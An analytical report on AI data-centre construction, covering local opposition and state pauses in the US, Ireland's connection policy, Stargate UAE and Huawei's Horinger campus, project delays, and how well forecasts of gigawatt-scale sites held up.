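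Heatmap and Relae both count only projects that were stopped, so delays can't explain the gap for the third quarter. Of Relae's 16 projects, local governments formally refused seven, zoning bans ended four and developers withdrew five. Heatmap may have found more projects, or used higher values for the same ones.

A single large project can change a quarter's total. At Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt, the 3 to 6 GW estimated for the Digital Gateway, which QTS abandoned in July, would have cost $36 billion to $72 billion for land, buildings and utility works, or $114 billion to $228 billion with the computers. Depending on the method, the project could account for half or all of Heatmap's third-quarter total. Data Center Watch can't have counted Project Jupiter at its announced $165 billion in either quarter, although the project had permit trouble in March.

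Heatmap considers its total an undercount because only about 60% of developers disclose a project's value, and they are least likely to do so early on, when a proposal is most likely to fail. If the total includes only disclosed values, and the other 40% of projects are worth the same on average, the real total would be about $430 billion. Heatmap also leaves out some projects stalled by the pauses in Texas and New York.

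Data Center Watch's fall from $130 billion to $68 billion doesn't mean that opposition weakened, because its quarterly figures have always varied widely. Its *Q2 2025 Update* (2025) recorded $98 billion for that quarter, but its total for the whole year was only $156 billion. The group also says that the 45 projects were more than half of the large developments it began tracking in the quarter. That share may overstate opposition across the industry, since an organisation that looks for opposition is less likely to notice a project that nobody opposes.

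The research firm RegLayer found in October that at least 47 large projects had been postponed, cancelled or blocked. The figure was widely reported, but CNews' headline, *ИИ-бум на $10 трлн «дал трещину». Отменено строительство 47 ЦОДов* (2026), overstates the finding by describing all 47 as cancelled.

These totals are hard to convert into lost computing power. Heatmap's $260 billion would pay for about 7 GW of capacity if computers are included, or 22 GW if it covers only land, buildings and utility works. Most of that capacity was also years from opening.

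### Do the limits apply where companies are building?

Knuhtsen and colleagues argued in June 2026 that the cancellations and moratoriums in the headlines had almost no effect on construction. They wrote that the developers of most cancelled projects had not ordered equipment or secured a grid connection, and that none of the places with moratoriums had any data centres. Four Indiana counties had imposed moratoriums by April, and the forecasters' model included nothing beyond early-stage proposals in any of them.

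Their forecasts support this for 2026. Over six months, their estimate of the capacity that hyperscalers would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1%, and their estimate for rented data centres changed by less than 5%. But a building that opens in 2026 usually broke ground in 2024 or 2025, before most of the opposition, so these forecasts are weak evidence about later years.

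The claim about location was true in June but out of date by October. New York, Texas and Oregon paused permits or grid approvals within four months. By late November, according to Cleanview, governors or governors-elect in nine states had imposed or promised a pause, and those states had 41% of the country's planned data-centre capacity.

The 41% is an upper limit on what these pauses could stop. A promised pause may turn out to be short or narrow, and Texas had already resumed issuing environmental permits after eight weeks. Much planned capacity is also unlikely to be built in any state. CNews reports that analysts at Bernstein think only about 35% of planned sites are realistic.

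Capacity already under construction is far safer, because most of the pledges would affect only projects that haven't started. The main exception is the Texas freeze on grid approvals. If the 58 GW that Cleanview counted as under construction in November were spread across the country in the same way as planned capacity, about 24 GW would be in the nine states.

The other half of the SemiAnalysis argument, that opposition mostly stops early-stage projects, still looks right. A project that hadn't broken ground by late November 2026 would normally open between May and November 2028. Even a fully prefabricated building would take until about November 2027. The new limits will remove very little capacity from 2027 but could remove a lot from 2028 and 2029.

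If local opposition slows construction, the first sign should be a fall in construction starts. Developers started 8.4 GW from July to September, down 28% from a record 11.7 GW in the previous quarter. They started another 4.6 GW in October, the second-highest month on record. Three buildings made up more than a third of October's total, and if they had started a month earlier, the third quarter would have reached 10 GW. It is too soon to tell whether opposition is slowing construction nationally.

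Customers leased a record 13.5 GW of data-centre capacity in North America from July to September, while Heatmap counted $130 billion of cancellations in the same quarter, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). With demand this high and fewer places to build, sites that already have approval and power should become more valuable.

### Payments, lawsuits and federal law

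Technology companies have started to offer residents more. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need, and asked lawmakers for rules to protect residents. Amazon agreed to give $5 million to a county housing fund when it dropped a planned campus in Loudoun County, according to Tom's Hardware.

President Trump wants developers to pay nearby communities a dividend. Developers could afford a generous one, because by the Carnegie estimate a year's delay costs a 100 MW site more than $500 million, or more than $50,000 for every person in a town of 10,000. Payments would help most where people object to higher electricity bills, and less where they object to noise or the loss of farmland.

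Trump also said data centres would have to generate their own electricity and give or sell the surplus to the community. This requirement could increase local opposition, because on-site gas plants led to the lawsuit over xAI's turbines and many of the objections to Project Jupiter. These plants also need the air permits that New York and Oregon have stopped issuing.

Other developers are going to court, and some have begun to win, according to TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026). In Marana, Arizona, a group submitted about 2,800 signatures to force a vote on the rezoning for Beale's 600-acre campus. The town clerk ruled the petitions invalid because they left out the legal descriptions of the land. The group then tried to withdraw them, but the clerk refused. Beale sued to make the town allow the withdrawal, and a second residents'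 group sued to have the petitions accepted.

In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that residents could not force a vote on tax breaks for a data centre. The ruling came less than a month after the first petition. Zoning lawsuits can take far longer, as the 31 months of litigation over the Digital Gateway showed, so a developer could win and still miss a 2027 deadline.

Federal pre-emption, a law overriding state and local rules, would be the most powerful response, but only Congress could pass it. After the election, some leading House Democrats instead called for a national moratorium on new data centres, Planetizen reported. Even if Congress did override the state pauses early in 2027, a data centre approved then would normally not open until the second half of 2028.

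## Ireland, Abu Dhabi and Inner Mongolia: building outside the United States

American pauses and ballot measures don't apply abroad, so a company could build there instead. IFP expects this to happen if American power generation grows too slowly. A scenario writer can also move construction abroad, as long as the other country has spare power, allows construction and can get the chips.

### Four years of restrictions around Dublin

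Irish data centres used 5% of the country's electricity in 2015 and 21% in 2023, according to the *Review of Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2025) by Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU). Data centres accounted for 85% of the growth in demand.

In November 2021 the CRU, Ireland's energy regulator, told the grid companies to offer a data centre a connection only if this was consistent with the needs of the electricity system. EirGrid, which runs the national grid, stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin. The CRU said a moratorium would be inappropriate, but the criteria were strict enough to have the effect of one, according to a briefing by the law firm William Fry, *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*.

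The CRU published its replacement policy on 12 December 2025, just over four years after the restrictions began. Mondaq's *CRU sets out revised grid connection pathway for data centres* reports that a draft in February 2025 followed a 19-month review, so the review started around July 2023, 20 months after the restrictions. The CRU then took another ten months to finalise the policy. New York's pause also ends only when officials finish a study, so the Irish case is a reason to doubt that it will last just a year.

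The new policy covers all new applications, according to Arthur Cox's *New connection policy for data centres in Ireland* (2025). DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) lists the main criteria for data centres above 10 MVA (roughly 10 MW):

- The developer must provide new generation on the site or nearby that can run on demand.
- New renewable generation must match at least 80% of the data centre's annual electricity use.
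- The grid companies must consider the location, including whether the local network is already short of capacity.

In Ireland, a new data centre's power plant must also supply homes and businesses, according to The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025). O'Neill and Loughrey, in *Re-balancing the digital bargain*, see this as a change from something like a moratorium to conditional access.

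The conditions are expensive to meet at AI scale. If wind farms averaged 30% of their maximum output, a data centre drawing 100 MW around the clock would need about 270 MW of new turbines to cover 80% of its use. A 1 GW campus would need 2.7 GW, plus the power plant that runs on demand. A developer who applied on the day of the decision would still need a grid study and then 18 to 24 months of construction, so data centres from new applications are unlikely to open before 2028.

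### Opposition in the rest of Europe

Scotland has frozen planning permission for new hyperscale data centres, citing Ireland's experience, and Denmark has passed a law that could put data centres at the back of the queue for electricity, according to The News International's *Data centre backlash hits $42bn of Europe projects*.

The same article cites the European Data Center Monitor, which found more than 70 projects blocked or curtailed between January and April 2026, apparently about as many as in the whole of 2025. "Curtailed" presumably includes projects that went ahead at a smaller size.

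The $42 billion in the headline is an estimate by the research firm STL Partners of European investment disrupted by delays and cancellations. Its American figure is about $77 billion, far below Heatmap's $260 billion for cancellations alone, so the firm must count more narrowly. The ratio between its two figures is more useful than the totals, and shows that Europe has had more than half as much investment disrupted as the United States, although it has far less AI computing power.

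### Stargate UAE

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has few of these problems. State-backed companies plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). One of the new plants is a 1 GW gas-fired station for data centres.

In May 2025 the UAE and the United States announced a campus near Abu Dhabi with room for 5 GW. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building for OpenAI. G42 started with two buildings that will have a combined capacity of 200 MW. The other 4 GW of the campus is still only planned.

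Crews began clearing land for the two buildings on 9 June 2025, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026). The table shows how the expected dates have changed since. The October figures come from The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025), and the December target comes from Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025).

| Date of forecast | Who made it | First 200 MW | Full 1 GW |
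|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | G42 | 2026 | About October 2028 |
| December 2025 | Head of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund | July–September 2026 | Not given |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI | December 2026 | January 2028 |

Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction on 23 November 2026, so the first buildings appear to have missed their third-quarter target by nearly two months. If they open in December, construction will have taken 18 months from land clearing, which is normal in the United States.

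In June 2026 officials said 500 MW would be running by the end of the year, according to Zawya's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In November 2025 Epoch AI had seen only the two 100 MW buildings under construction, so 500 MW looks very unlikely.

Epoch AI's dates are uncertain because its latest sharp image of the site is a year old. It based the December estimate partly on a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which is more than a year late. The January 2028 date for the full gigawatt looks too early. Epoch AI assumed that eight more buildings started around the beginning of 2026 or soon after, before the effects of a war were known, and its date is nine months earlier than G42's own schedule.

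### What delayed the first buildings

No report attributes the delay to a permit. Export licences are a more plausible cause, because American companies needed government approval to send advanced chips to the UAE. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that approval could take months and often came late.

The United States issued the first licences for Nvidia chip sales to projects in the UAE in October 2025, five months after the two governments made their deal, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). The licences covered American customers such as Oracle and excluded G42, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports. G42 got approval in November for the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips (Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced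 Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025)).

But the buildings weren't ready for chips at that point. By February 2026 the contractor had put up the structures and was still installing the mechanical and electrical systems, according to Zawya's *ALEC says work is progressing on the first 200MW of Stargate*. The first chips had reached the country by 9 May, when the UAE's ambassador in Washington said the 200 MW would come online "very soon" (Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026)). The wait for licences therefore overlapped with construction and probably didn't determine the opening date.

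Chip licences could have become the main limit later. Epoch AI infers from reported agreements that G42, Oracle or both could buy 100,000 advanced chips a year. About 100,000 chips use some 200 MW at Abilene, so buying enough to use a gigawatt would have taken around five years at that rate. A rule in the Federal Register has let approved companies in the UAE buy the chips without licences since 10 July 2026. G42's exemption lasts until about April 2027, and the next stage depends on what happens then.

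The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, seems a likelier cause of the missed target, though no source confirms it. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops. Builders are modifying the first phase to protect it from attack, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The war has also disrupted the ports that bring in building materials, and may make it harder to recruit engineers. (It helped with the chips, since Washington relaxed its rules partly to reward the UAE for joining the fighting.)

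Officials now want to spread the remaining capacity over several sites, some of it underground. Reuters couldn't establish how this would affect the timetable, but each extra site needs its own grid connection, cooling and backup power. G42 says work is progressing as planned.

### Horinger

Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows what China can build with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the following estimates:

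| Date | What opened | Total IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | Land clearing begins | 0 | 0 |
| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 | 42 MW | 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 | 87 MW | 41,000 |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 | 170 MW | 81,000 |
| December 2026 (projected) | Building 2 | 216 MW | 104,000 |
| February 2028 (projected) | Building 6 | 351 MW | 141,000 |

The first building on the Inner Mongolia campus took 20 months from land clearing, about as long as an ordinary American project. The campus took 34 months to reach 170 MW, while Colossus 2 passed five times that capacity in 15 months. Any advantage China has in permitting did not make this campus quick to build.

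By February 2025, Buildings 1 and 4 were structurally complete, except that Building 4 lacked several cooling towers. Building 1 was running less than four months later, but Building 4 took about 15 months. A chip shortage or late cooling equipment could explain the difference.

Computing capacity provides much stronger evidence of a chip shortage. According to Epoch AI, Horinger has about 18% as much IT power as Colossus 2 had in June 2026, but only 7% as much computing capacity. Its installed chips, Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, therefore deliver less than half as much computing per megawatt. Building 6 will use a newer model, the Ascend 950DT, but Epoch AI projects that the building will add 135 MW and only 37,000 H100-equivalents, which is even less per megawatt.

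### Would faster permits help China?

Huawei can't make enough chips, mainly because it lacks high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. By then Nvidia will also get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two gaps suggests that Huawei will produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2028.

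Other Chinese projects face the same limit. DeepSeek is building a site of roughly 1 GW in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028 (The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*). It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips, and the opening date depends on whether Huawei can make them (Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160,000 Huawei chips to power AI push*). If each chip uses as much power as Epoch AI's figures for Building 6 imply, 160,000 would use less than 300 MW, so the site could have far more electricity than those chips need.

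China can still build large campuses. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) projects that another site in Ulanqab will grow from 221 to 700 MW of IT power by the third quarter of 2027. But unless the United States sold China better chips, quicker permits would mostly produce more buildings without enough processors to fill them. Three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make itself until at least 2028, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Imports on that scale would make fast construction very important.

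AI 2027 correctly gives its Chinese site power long before it has enough chips. American companies can't use spare buildings in China, because it is illegal to send Nvidia's best chips there.

### How long it takes in each country

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, compares ten countries by how long a developer waits between project approval and running chips. The last two columns apply the paper's estimates to particular dates.

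| Country | Months | Approval needed to open by December 2027 | Opening if approved in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 | February 2026 | October 2028 |
| United States | 24 | December 2025 | December 2028 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | February 2025 | October 2029 |
| South Korea | 40 | August 2024 | April 2030 |
| Germany | 42 | June 2024 | June 2030 |

These are rough medians for a major operator, based on completed and announced projects. The financial model that uses them assumes a 100 MW data centre, and the waits average projects that use the grid with those that generate their own power. Most importantly, the waits exclude early planning and land permits, where the Digital Gateway spent its five years. The figures also assume no war. Phillips-Robins and colleagues consider delays of six months and a year from the conflict, and a one-year delay would make the UAE as slow as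 the United Kingdom.

Ireland and China aren't among the ten countries. Ireland would almost certainly come last, because developers around Dublin waited longer for a new connection policy than a German project takes from approval to opening. Horinger, in China, took 31 months to reach 87 MW, which would be closer to the United Kingdom's time than to the United States', although those months are counted from land clearing.

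The British figure may already be out of date. Grid connections take about three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere in Britain, so the Scottish freeze affects the area where developers could get power soonest.

### How much could move

AI 2027 already depends on foreign construction. Dean's forecast for 2027 is 33 GW, with 27 GW in the United States and about 6 GW in other countries. If the United States fell 10% short, other countries would have to build about 2.7 GW more to make up the difference, an increase of over 40%.

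Stargate UAE is the clearest example of a foreign site that could help an American company in time. Its first 200 MW of IT power would need about 240 to 280 MW of facility power, or 1% of the American build. The full gigawatt would be about 5% and will probably open in 2028. OpenAI has counted on this capacity since 2025, so it can't make up for a late campus in New Mexico.

A company could instead rent existing computers abroad to run its models and keep its American ones for training. Renting would be much quicker than building, but someone else would have to give up those computers.

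For a scenario set in 2027, a reasonable estimate is that a few hundred megawatts of capacity could move abroad, and at most a gigawatt. More could move from late 2028. In the Carnegie model, a one-year delay in the United States would make the UAE, Finland, Canada and India more profitable places to build. France and Australia also have plans for gigawatt-scale sites. But a company that gives up on an American site in December 2026 would normally wait until October 2028 for a replacement in the UAE, even if the Emirati authorities approved it immediately and the war caused no further delay.

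## How often projects run late: two sites and the national counts

A data centre can open late even after its developer has secured land, permits and power. Knuhtsen and colleagues traced two American cases, in New Jersey and in Denton, Texas, where the promised dates slipped during construction.

### New Jersey: four months become ten

Nebius rents AI computing power to other companies. The developer DataOne is building Nebius's main American campus, a 300 MW site in New Jersey. In March 2025 DataOne aimed to deliver the first 50 MW in four months by relying on precast parts and a lot of prefabrication, although it had no record of building data centres in the United States.

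| Date | What DataOne promised | What it had delivered |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September, 100 MW by December | Nothing |
| June 2025 | First delivery in August | Nothing |
| September 2025 | All 50 MW "imminently" | Nothing, but chillers for 25 MW were going onto the roof |
| October 2025 | No new date | 25 MW |
| Mid-December 2025 | No new date | About 25 MW |
| January or February 2026 | No new date | 50 MW (SemiAnalysis estimate) |

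Suppliers caused the first slip. An executive on the project wrote on LinkedIn that late deliveries had turned four months into six. Fit-out and commissioning then took another four or five months. The shell had gone up very quickly, but the chillers for the second 25 MW were still not in place in mid-December, almost three months after the executive called delivery imminent.

The length of the project's delay depends on which promise it is measured against. The first 50 MW came six or seven months later than the four-month target, and four or five months later than the September date that DataOne also gave. The end-of-year promise was the furthest from being met, since only about a quarter of the 100 MW was running in mid-December.

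The build was still fast. Ten or eleven months is about half the conventional schedule for a 50 MW building, and a little less than the 12 to 18 months that Bontigui and colleagues allow for a fully modular one. Nebius's customers had to wait, but the delay had more to do with DataOne's original target than with any unusual difficulty on the site.

### Denton: three reports to investors

Core Scientific prepares buildings with power and cooling for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. In its results for the third quarter of 2024, Core Scientific said it planned to begin delivering all the sites it had promised CoreWeave, including Denton, by the end of June 2025.

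One quarter later, Core Scientific disclosed permitting problems, which it said it had resolved with CoreWeave's help, and a redesign connected with Nvidia's GB200 chips. It planned to add 70 MW at Denton and now promised CoreWeave 250 MW by the end of 2025. In its filing for the second quarter of 2025, the company blamed weather and construction problems for further delays and pushed delivery towards the end of the year.

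On 29 October 2025 a satellite image showed several buildings at Denton without any chillers. If chillers took as long to install and test there as in New Jersey, Core Scientific could not deliver 250 MW in the two months it had left. Knuhtsen and colleagues also suspect that a transformer had exploded.

It was hard to tell from the filings alone how late Denton was. The first promised date was for beginning delivery and the second was for delivering 250 MW, so the gap between them doesn't measure the delay. The explanation also changed each time. No single shortage delayed the site, which makes this sort of delay hard to predict from a list of known bottlenecks. Experienced builders allow extra time for it without knowing which problem will arise.

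The effect on CoreWeave was limited because it uses many sites. SemiAnalysis warned its clients about Denton before CoreWeave's third-quarter 2025 results, but judged that other sites were on time. It forecast that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, the same as the company's guidance.

### The claim that half of 2026 is late

On 1 April 2026 Bloomberg published an article on the data-centre industry's dependence on Chinese electrical equipment. It included figures from Sightline Climate, a research firm that expected about 12 GW of American data centres to open in 2026 but found only about 5 GW under construction. Within days, other outlets were reporting that half of the year's data centres had been delayed or cancelled.

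A project that hadn't broken ground by April had almost no chance of opening by December, since even the New Jersey building took ten months. If Sightline's figures were right, about 7 GW would be late, though not necessarily cancelled.

Knuhtsen and colleagues reject the figures for two reasons. They think 5 GW is far too low, because the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than that under construction. They also argue that most of the unstarted projects were never realistic candidates for 2026, so counting them as delayed makes little sense.

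Their examples support the second argument. A company called Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus named Data City, with 300 MW to open in 2026. Its website has little besides a "Contact Us" button, and satellite images show no work on the land. Another developer, CloudBurst, is planning 1.2 GW in San Marcos, Texas. It promised the first 50 MW by the third quarter of 2026, then by the fourth, and will probably miss that date too. Some public estimates list the whole 1.2 GW as due in 2026, so they would count a 50 MW delay as one 24 times as large.

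It isn't clear that Sightline made this kind of mistake. Knuhtsen and colleagues call its denominator of 12 GW hugely flawed, but it is close to what other forecasters expect. Goldman Sachs forecasts 13.6 GW for 2026, and SynMax thought in April that about 10 GW was likely. If Sightline had accepted every announcement as stated, its denominator would have been more than 30 GW.

Sightline's 5 GW figure is harder to defend. SynMax's 10 GW could open in 2026 only if builders had started nearly all of it by April, so Sightline probably missed about half of the work under way. The comparison with the two largest hyperscalers is weaker evidence, because their total may include buildings due in 2027 or later.

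The headline was probably wrong for 2026, even though delays are not rare. SynMax's forecast implies a shortfall of about a sixth against Sightline's 12 GW, and of two-thirds against all the capacity that developers claimed would open that year.

### How the counts fit together

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline | About 12 GW due in 2026 | About 5 GW under construction |
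| SynMax | Nearly 600 projects claiming to open in 2026, over 30 GW | About 200 likely, with 10 GW |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | Projects that SemiAnalysis already considered realistic | Forecast for the end of 2026 moved by less than 5% in six months |
| SynMax | 138 projects due in 2025, with 9 GW | Median build five months shorter than before |

Apart from Sightline's 5 GW, these results are compatible. Suppose developers announce 30 GW for a given year but start only 10 GW in time. A journalist who compares openings with announcements will find two-thirds missing. A forecaster who counted only the 10 GW will see almost no change. Someone who times the 10 GW from land clearing may find that crews are building faster than ever.

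Most projects stopped by local opposition had not reached construction or ordered equipment, so they appear only in the first of these comparisons. When a developer that has ordered equipment drops out, the manufacturer gives its place in the queue to the next buyer, and several large manufacturers have queues of three to four years. One company's cancellation can therefore let another build its campus sooner, so adding up every delayed and cancelled project would overstate how much capacity the country loses.

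SynMax's totals don't support the suggestion by Knuhtsen and colleagues that inexperienced developers with huge campuses account for much of the problem. Both the 600 claimed projects and the 200 likely ones average around 50 MW, so the unlikely projects were no larger on average than the likely ones. Inexperience may still matter, but size alone is a poor guide to which announcements are real.

SynMax also found that size has little effect on construction speed once work begins. Large campuses made up 94% of its 2025 sample and often took no longer than smaller sites. SynMax attributes this to standard designs, more closely integrated supply chains that shorten lead times, and temporary buildings like Meta's tents.

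The five-month improvement may be overstated, though. SynMax excludes the tents and extreme delays from its medians. It also compares the 9 GW in its sample with the roughly 11 GW added nationally in 2025, which suggests that the sample consists mostly of projects that opened. If so, it leaves out projects that missed the year altogether. The industry's fast growth adds another bias, because many projects are recent and only the quickest of those have had time to finish.

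### Who is selling the forecasts

SemiAnalysis and SynMax both sell the data behind their claims. The SemiAnalysis article is partly an advertisement and harshly criticizes cheap rival databases that people build from press releases with AI coding tools. SynMax sells early warning of delays, which is worth more if delays are common and companies hide them. Both firms gain if investors distrust public announcements.

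Companies that sell competing project lists agree on the main point, that most announced projects won't open on time but most of those under construction will eventually open. Outsiders can't check the lists without paying.

SemiAnalysis's main evidence is also weaker than it sounds. A forecast can stay nearly unchanged for six months and still be wrong, and matching CoreWeave's guidance doesn't show that it matches what CoreWeave builds. SemiAnalysis can also be too pessimistic. Its 2029 date for Project Jupiter already looks too late.

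### Scoring Epoch AI's gigawatt forecast

Epoch AI publishes its dates and updates for free, so anyone can check their accuracy. In November 2025, it named five American sites that would probably reach 1 GW of facility power in 2026 and gave a month for each. Quartz later described them as five sites of a gigawatt or more, leaving out the warning that the Microsoft site was "borderline".

The database lists IT power, so the score depends on how that is converted to facility power. At Epoch AI's usual ratios of 1.2 to 1.4, a site reaches 1 GW of facility power when its IT power is between 714 and 833 MW. Abilene has a specific estimate of 147 MW of facility power per building, so it needs seven of its eight buildings to reach 1 GW.

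| Site | Forecast | Passed 1 GW | Delay from the end of the forecast month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | January 2026 | 23 March 2026 (estimate) | 7 weeks |
| xAI, Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between 6 April and 15 June 2026 | 5–15 weeks |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville, Georgia | March 2026 | Not on current plans | No date |
| Meta, Prometheus | May 2026 | January–July 2027 (projected) | 7.5–13.5 months |
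| Oracle, Abilene | July 2026 | 1 November 2026 (estimate) | 3 months |

None of the five met its date, but three appear to have passed a gigawatt in 2026.

New Carlisle went from 626 to 910 MW of IT power in March, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. Amazon's design has no outdoor cooling units to count, so Epoch AI inferred the date from how long earlier buildings had taken. In June, Epoch AI expected the next two buildings on the 21st of that month, but it now expects them on 19 October, partly because it added four months for commissioning and unfinished cooling to the usual five months after the roof is on. This is further evidence that the five-month default is too short.

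Colossus 2 has kept growing. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still listed it at 946 MW of IT power, behind New Carlisle. Epoch AI's latest figure is 1,246 MW, which makes it the largest known AI data centre again.

The company should have revised its completion dates for Abilene sooner. In March 2026 the remaining six buildings were still due by mid-year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026). In April a post by Oracle implied that only two buildings were running, and Epoch AI moved its completion date for the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog*.

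The November date is a forecast. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log generated automatically from the database, marked the last two buildings as running on 1 November because the estimated date had arrived. Three weeks later, Faisal (2026) still called the campus "nearly complete" in *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded*, so the true delay may be longer than three months.

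For the Microsoft site, the main error was in size rather than timing. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts it at 636 MW of IT power, or 760 to 890 MW of facility power, with no further growth planned. All four buildings were running by mid-June, so the site was probably a few months late as well. Two more buildings are going up on the same campus, but it isn't known whether Microsoft will use them. IT power estimates can be wrong by a factor of 1.4, so the site could already be over a gigawatt, though that seems unlikely.

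### Finished tents without power

Prometheus missed its date by the most, although Meta's tents there went up faster than a conventional building would have. Part of the miss arose because Epoch AI stopped counting five ordinary data centres and one tent in April 2026, having wrongly assumed they were for AI. This cut the site's planned computing capacity by about a sixth. If those buildings would have added a fifth to the site's power, it would have had between 970 MW and 1.14 GW at the end of November under the old count. That might have been enough to meet the target, though six months late.

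The larger cause of delay is electricity. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes sets of six tents, with each set depending on its own gas plant. On 31 August 2026, an infrared drone video showed heat coming from the roof vents of four of the six southern tents. Turbines totalling about 139 MW, or 69% of their plant's capacity, were running, which is consistent with four of the six tents operating. The northern tents looked complete, but a video from 19 August showed no turbines running at the plant for the first six of them.

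Both plants should have been fully running by 30 November, which would bring Prometheus to 676 MW of IT power. The last six tents may have to wait for a third plant until July 2028, nearly two years after the tents looked finished, although Epoch AI calls the 2028 date conservative.

The drone evidence also shows that satellite images can easily mislead. Epoch AI had put Prometheus at 493 MW in May 2026, but now thinks the figure was 368 MW, because tents that looked complete weren't yet running.

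For an AI scenario, total capacity matters more than how many sites pass a threshold. The forecast implied at least 5 GW across the five sites by the end of July 2026. They had about 4 GW by then, based on the lower conversion ratio. They have about 5.5 GW on the latest figures, because growth at Colossus 2 and New Carlisle has made up for the two sites that fell short. The group as a whole was therefore roughly four months late.

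### Predicting from similar projects

Reference-class forecasting means predicting how a project will turn out from the record of similar projects. The forecaster finds out how those projects' results differed from their plans, starts from the typical result, and adjusts it only if there is good evidence that the new project's details matter. This helps because builders plan for the steps they have thought of, which usually don't include events like a transformer explosion, while past results reflect the effects of such events.

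Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, did much to turn this idea into a practical method. He found that large projects usually finish late and over budget, while projects that repeat a standard module, such as solar farms, overrun much less. A data centre's building is increasingly a standard product, but a new gas plant or substation to power it is closer to a traditional large project. One would therefore expect modest delays to the building and occasional very long delays to its power supply, which fits Prometheus well.

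At the New Jersey site, ignoring DataOne's plan and using the range for fully modular buildings would also have produced a wrong forecast. A forecaster would have predicted 12 to 18 months, but the project took ten or eleven. That forecast would have been one to eight months too long, while DataOne's was six or seven months too short. The middle of the range, 15 months, would have been four or five months too long, which is only slightly better than DataOne's plan.

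A fair comparison depends heavily on choosing projects at the same stage. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) covers more than 350 campuses of over 100 MW that developers have announced since early 2021. The institute expects half of them to be built and half of those to reach their planned power, so it concludes that data centres will use a quarter of the planned power.

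That calculation is too pessimistic because it counts campuses that open at a smaller size as zero. If those campuses averaged half of their planned power, the total would be about 38%. The figures are also Uptime Institute's expectations, since many of the campuses are only a few years old. They are still a reasonable starting point for judging a new announcement, but it would be very misleading to apply them to a building that already has a roof.

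Epoch AI's five sites are a better comparison for a large campus that is well under way. Counting from the day each forecast was made, New Carlisle took 58% longer than expected, Abilene 35% longer, and Colossus 2 between 32% and 92% longer. Prometheus will take two to three times as long as expected, and the Microsoft site has no date. The median of the five is roughly 60% to 90% longer than expected. At that rate, a site forecast to take another year would take 19 to 23 months.

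Five sites are too few to put much weight on that multiplier. The three that passed a gigawatt were each one to three and a half months late, although their dates had been three to nine months away. Adding about three months may therefore work better than multiplying for a site that already has power. Neither rule is much use for a site still waiting for a power plant.

Epoch AI now uses the same approach within a single campus. The next 14 buildings at New Carlisle had visible foundations in May 2026. The first 16 took one year and ten months to go from a similar stage to operation, so Epoch AI projects that the next 14 will be operating in March 2028. This estimate allows for the site's usual delays without listing them individually.

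### What the record implies for 2027

SynMax's forecast for 2027 applies the same logic to the whole country. The research firm IIR Energy expects about 37 GW to open that year, but developers had not begun clearing land for about 20 GW of it by 4 August 2026, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026). At the median pace of about 18 months, a project that started on 4 August would open in February 2028.

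That leaves 17 GW that had started in time. SynMax expects completions in the low 20s of gigawatts, so a few gigawatts must come from projects outside that 17 GW. Some late starters will build faster than the median, IIR Energy's list may omit some projects, and some that miss 2026 will open in 2027. Martucci reports that Goldman Sachs expects only 50% to 60% of planned capacity to open in the next two years. That share of IIR Energy's 37 GW would be 18.5 to 22 GW.

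AI 2027's figures imply 27 GW in the United States for AI alone. If SynMax is right, the country will add less than that for all purposes combined, though companies could make up part of the difference by putting AI chips in existing buildings.

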